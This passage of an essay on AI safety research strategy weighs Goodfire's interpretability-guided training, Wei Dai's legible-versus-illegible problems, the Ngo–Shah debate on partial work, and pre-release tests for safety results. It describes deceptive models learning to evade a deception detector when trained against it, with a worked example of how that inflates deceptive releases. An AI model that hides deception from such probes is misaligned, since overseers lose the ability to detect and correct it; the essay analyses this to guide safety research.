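Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. If a training text solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate, ordinary training teaches the model both maths and pirate talk. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the change the text would make to the model into labelled parts, and wants an algorithm that keeps the maths and discards the rest. Just deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, because the model still learns pirate talk in another way.

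If this worked, developers could keep models from learning unintended lessons, such as the ones behind emergent misalignment. Experts could also explain in words what was wrong with an answer, which would give a model far more information than a single score. But Goodfire also expects models to learn from fewer examples and use computing power much more efficiently, and companies would want those gains whatever they thought about safety. Goodfire says, however, that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence.

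The main objection is that developers who train against a signal may make it less reliable as a check. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 models, 20 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of those with no false alarms. If the company withholds the 18, about 2.4% of the models it releases are deceptive. Now suppose it instead trains all 100 against the detector, and half of the deceptive models become honest while the other half learn to evade it. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but the remaining ten all pass the detector, so 10% of the released models are deceptive.

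Goodfire agrees that simple versions of such training teach a model to fool the probe. In its work on invented answers, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward. It reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe still worked on the trained model. These are a company's claims about its own method, and a model that invents facts isn't trying to hide anything from its developers.

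Goodfire suggests keeping an independent check by using fast tools such as SAEs during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. This helps only if the two sets of tools have different blind spots. Goodfire accepts that shared assumptions about how models represent concepts limit how different the tools can be, and that developers would have to test this approach extensively before using it on a leading model.

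### Solving the visible problems first

A safety result can bring forward a model's deployment even if it adds nothing to the model's abilities. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it and so probably won't allow deployment until it is solved. Solving it removes that obstacle, and they may then allow deployment despite illegible problems, which they don't notice or understand.

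Suppose developers deploy an AI as soon as researchers solve the visible problems. If those take eight years and a hidden problem takes six, the hidden problem is solved two years before deployment. If better tools cut the time for the visible problems to four years, deployment comes two years before the hidden problem is solved. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the concentration of power after AGI and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

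Dai's argument depends on leaders being willing to delay deployment. One commenter doubted that they are, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing deployment forward.

Dai also considers a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to solve visible problems to learn how to solve hidden ones. He would then ask whether working on even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable. Another commenter worried less about deployment dates than about solutions that make hidden problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

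For the team of five, Dai's argument favours the public test over the detector, because a detector could remove a company's last visible reason to wait, while a test that existing detectors fail would give the company another reason to wait.

### Whether partial work does more good than harm

These side effects are partly why Richard Ngo considers only principled work robustly positive. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, he adds that trying to get lucky with engineering-type work "isn't a neutral action", because such work can easily do harm too.

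Rohin Shah replied that almost any action might do harm, even a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. He judges partial work by its overall expected effect, which he thinks is good. He suspected that his real disagreement with Ngo might be about how to make decisions. If a project has an 80% chance of reducing risk by 3 units and a 20% chance of increasing it by 2 units, its expected effect is a reduction of 2 units. Shah would support that project, but someone who avoids anything that could backfire would not.

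Work that meets this stricter standard is hard to find. Shah agrees that science-type work is less likely to do harm, but Ngo's two favoured fields still have some spillover into capabilities. Soares feared that MIRI's theories might help people build more capable AI, and Goodfire wants to use interpretability to make training more efficient. Dai replied to Ngo that curiosity had driven most AI progress until recently, and so had helped to create the danger. Automating the research doesn't avoid the problem either. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* contains a concern that the organisation Resolution will produce a lot of capabilities progress by trying to automate alignment research, because building an automated capabilities researcher is so similar.

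Shah's way of deciding is better in principle, since a rule against any chance of harm would exclude nearly everything. But he doesn't measure the average effect, and the RLHF dispute shows how hard that would be. Christiano and Habryka roughly estimated the harm but not the benefit, so even if they had agreed on the number of weeks, they could still have disagreed about whether the work did more good than harm.

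### Tests before release

MIRI wanted time to decide which findings to develop and whom to share them with. A researcher with a reusable result can ask more specific questions before publishing it:

1. **Who gains most from it?** If it saves a product team more work than it saves a safety team, harmful use is likely.
2. **Does it raise general ability?** For a method, she can run ordinary ability tests with and without it. For a benchmark, she can calculate the correlation that Ren and colleagues recommend.
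3. **How soon would others have it?** She should estimate this separately for companies and for safety researchers, because early release may matter more to one group than to the other.
4. **Does it still work after someone trains against it?** If not, she can keep part of it private for testing.
5. **What will a company do once it has the result?** If it might deploy a system sooner, she can publish a list of the problems that remain.
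6. **Would a smaller release do?** A few trusted safety teams might get most of the benefit.

The team's public test for lie detectors would probably do well on most of these. It adds little to a model's abilities, and if the team keeps some of the examples private, nobody can train on them. The detector needs more care. The team could publish it together with the cases it misses, and reserve a second detector, which works differently, for audits. If the team found that training with the detector also made models more persuasive, it could let other safety teams try the detector before deciding whether to publish. During a long delay, though, nobody outside those teams could use the detector, and someone else might spend a year building the same thing.
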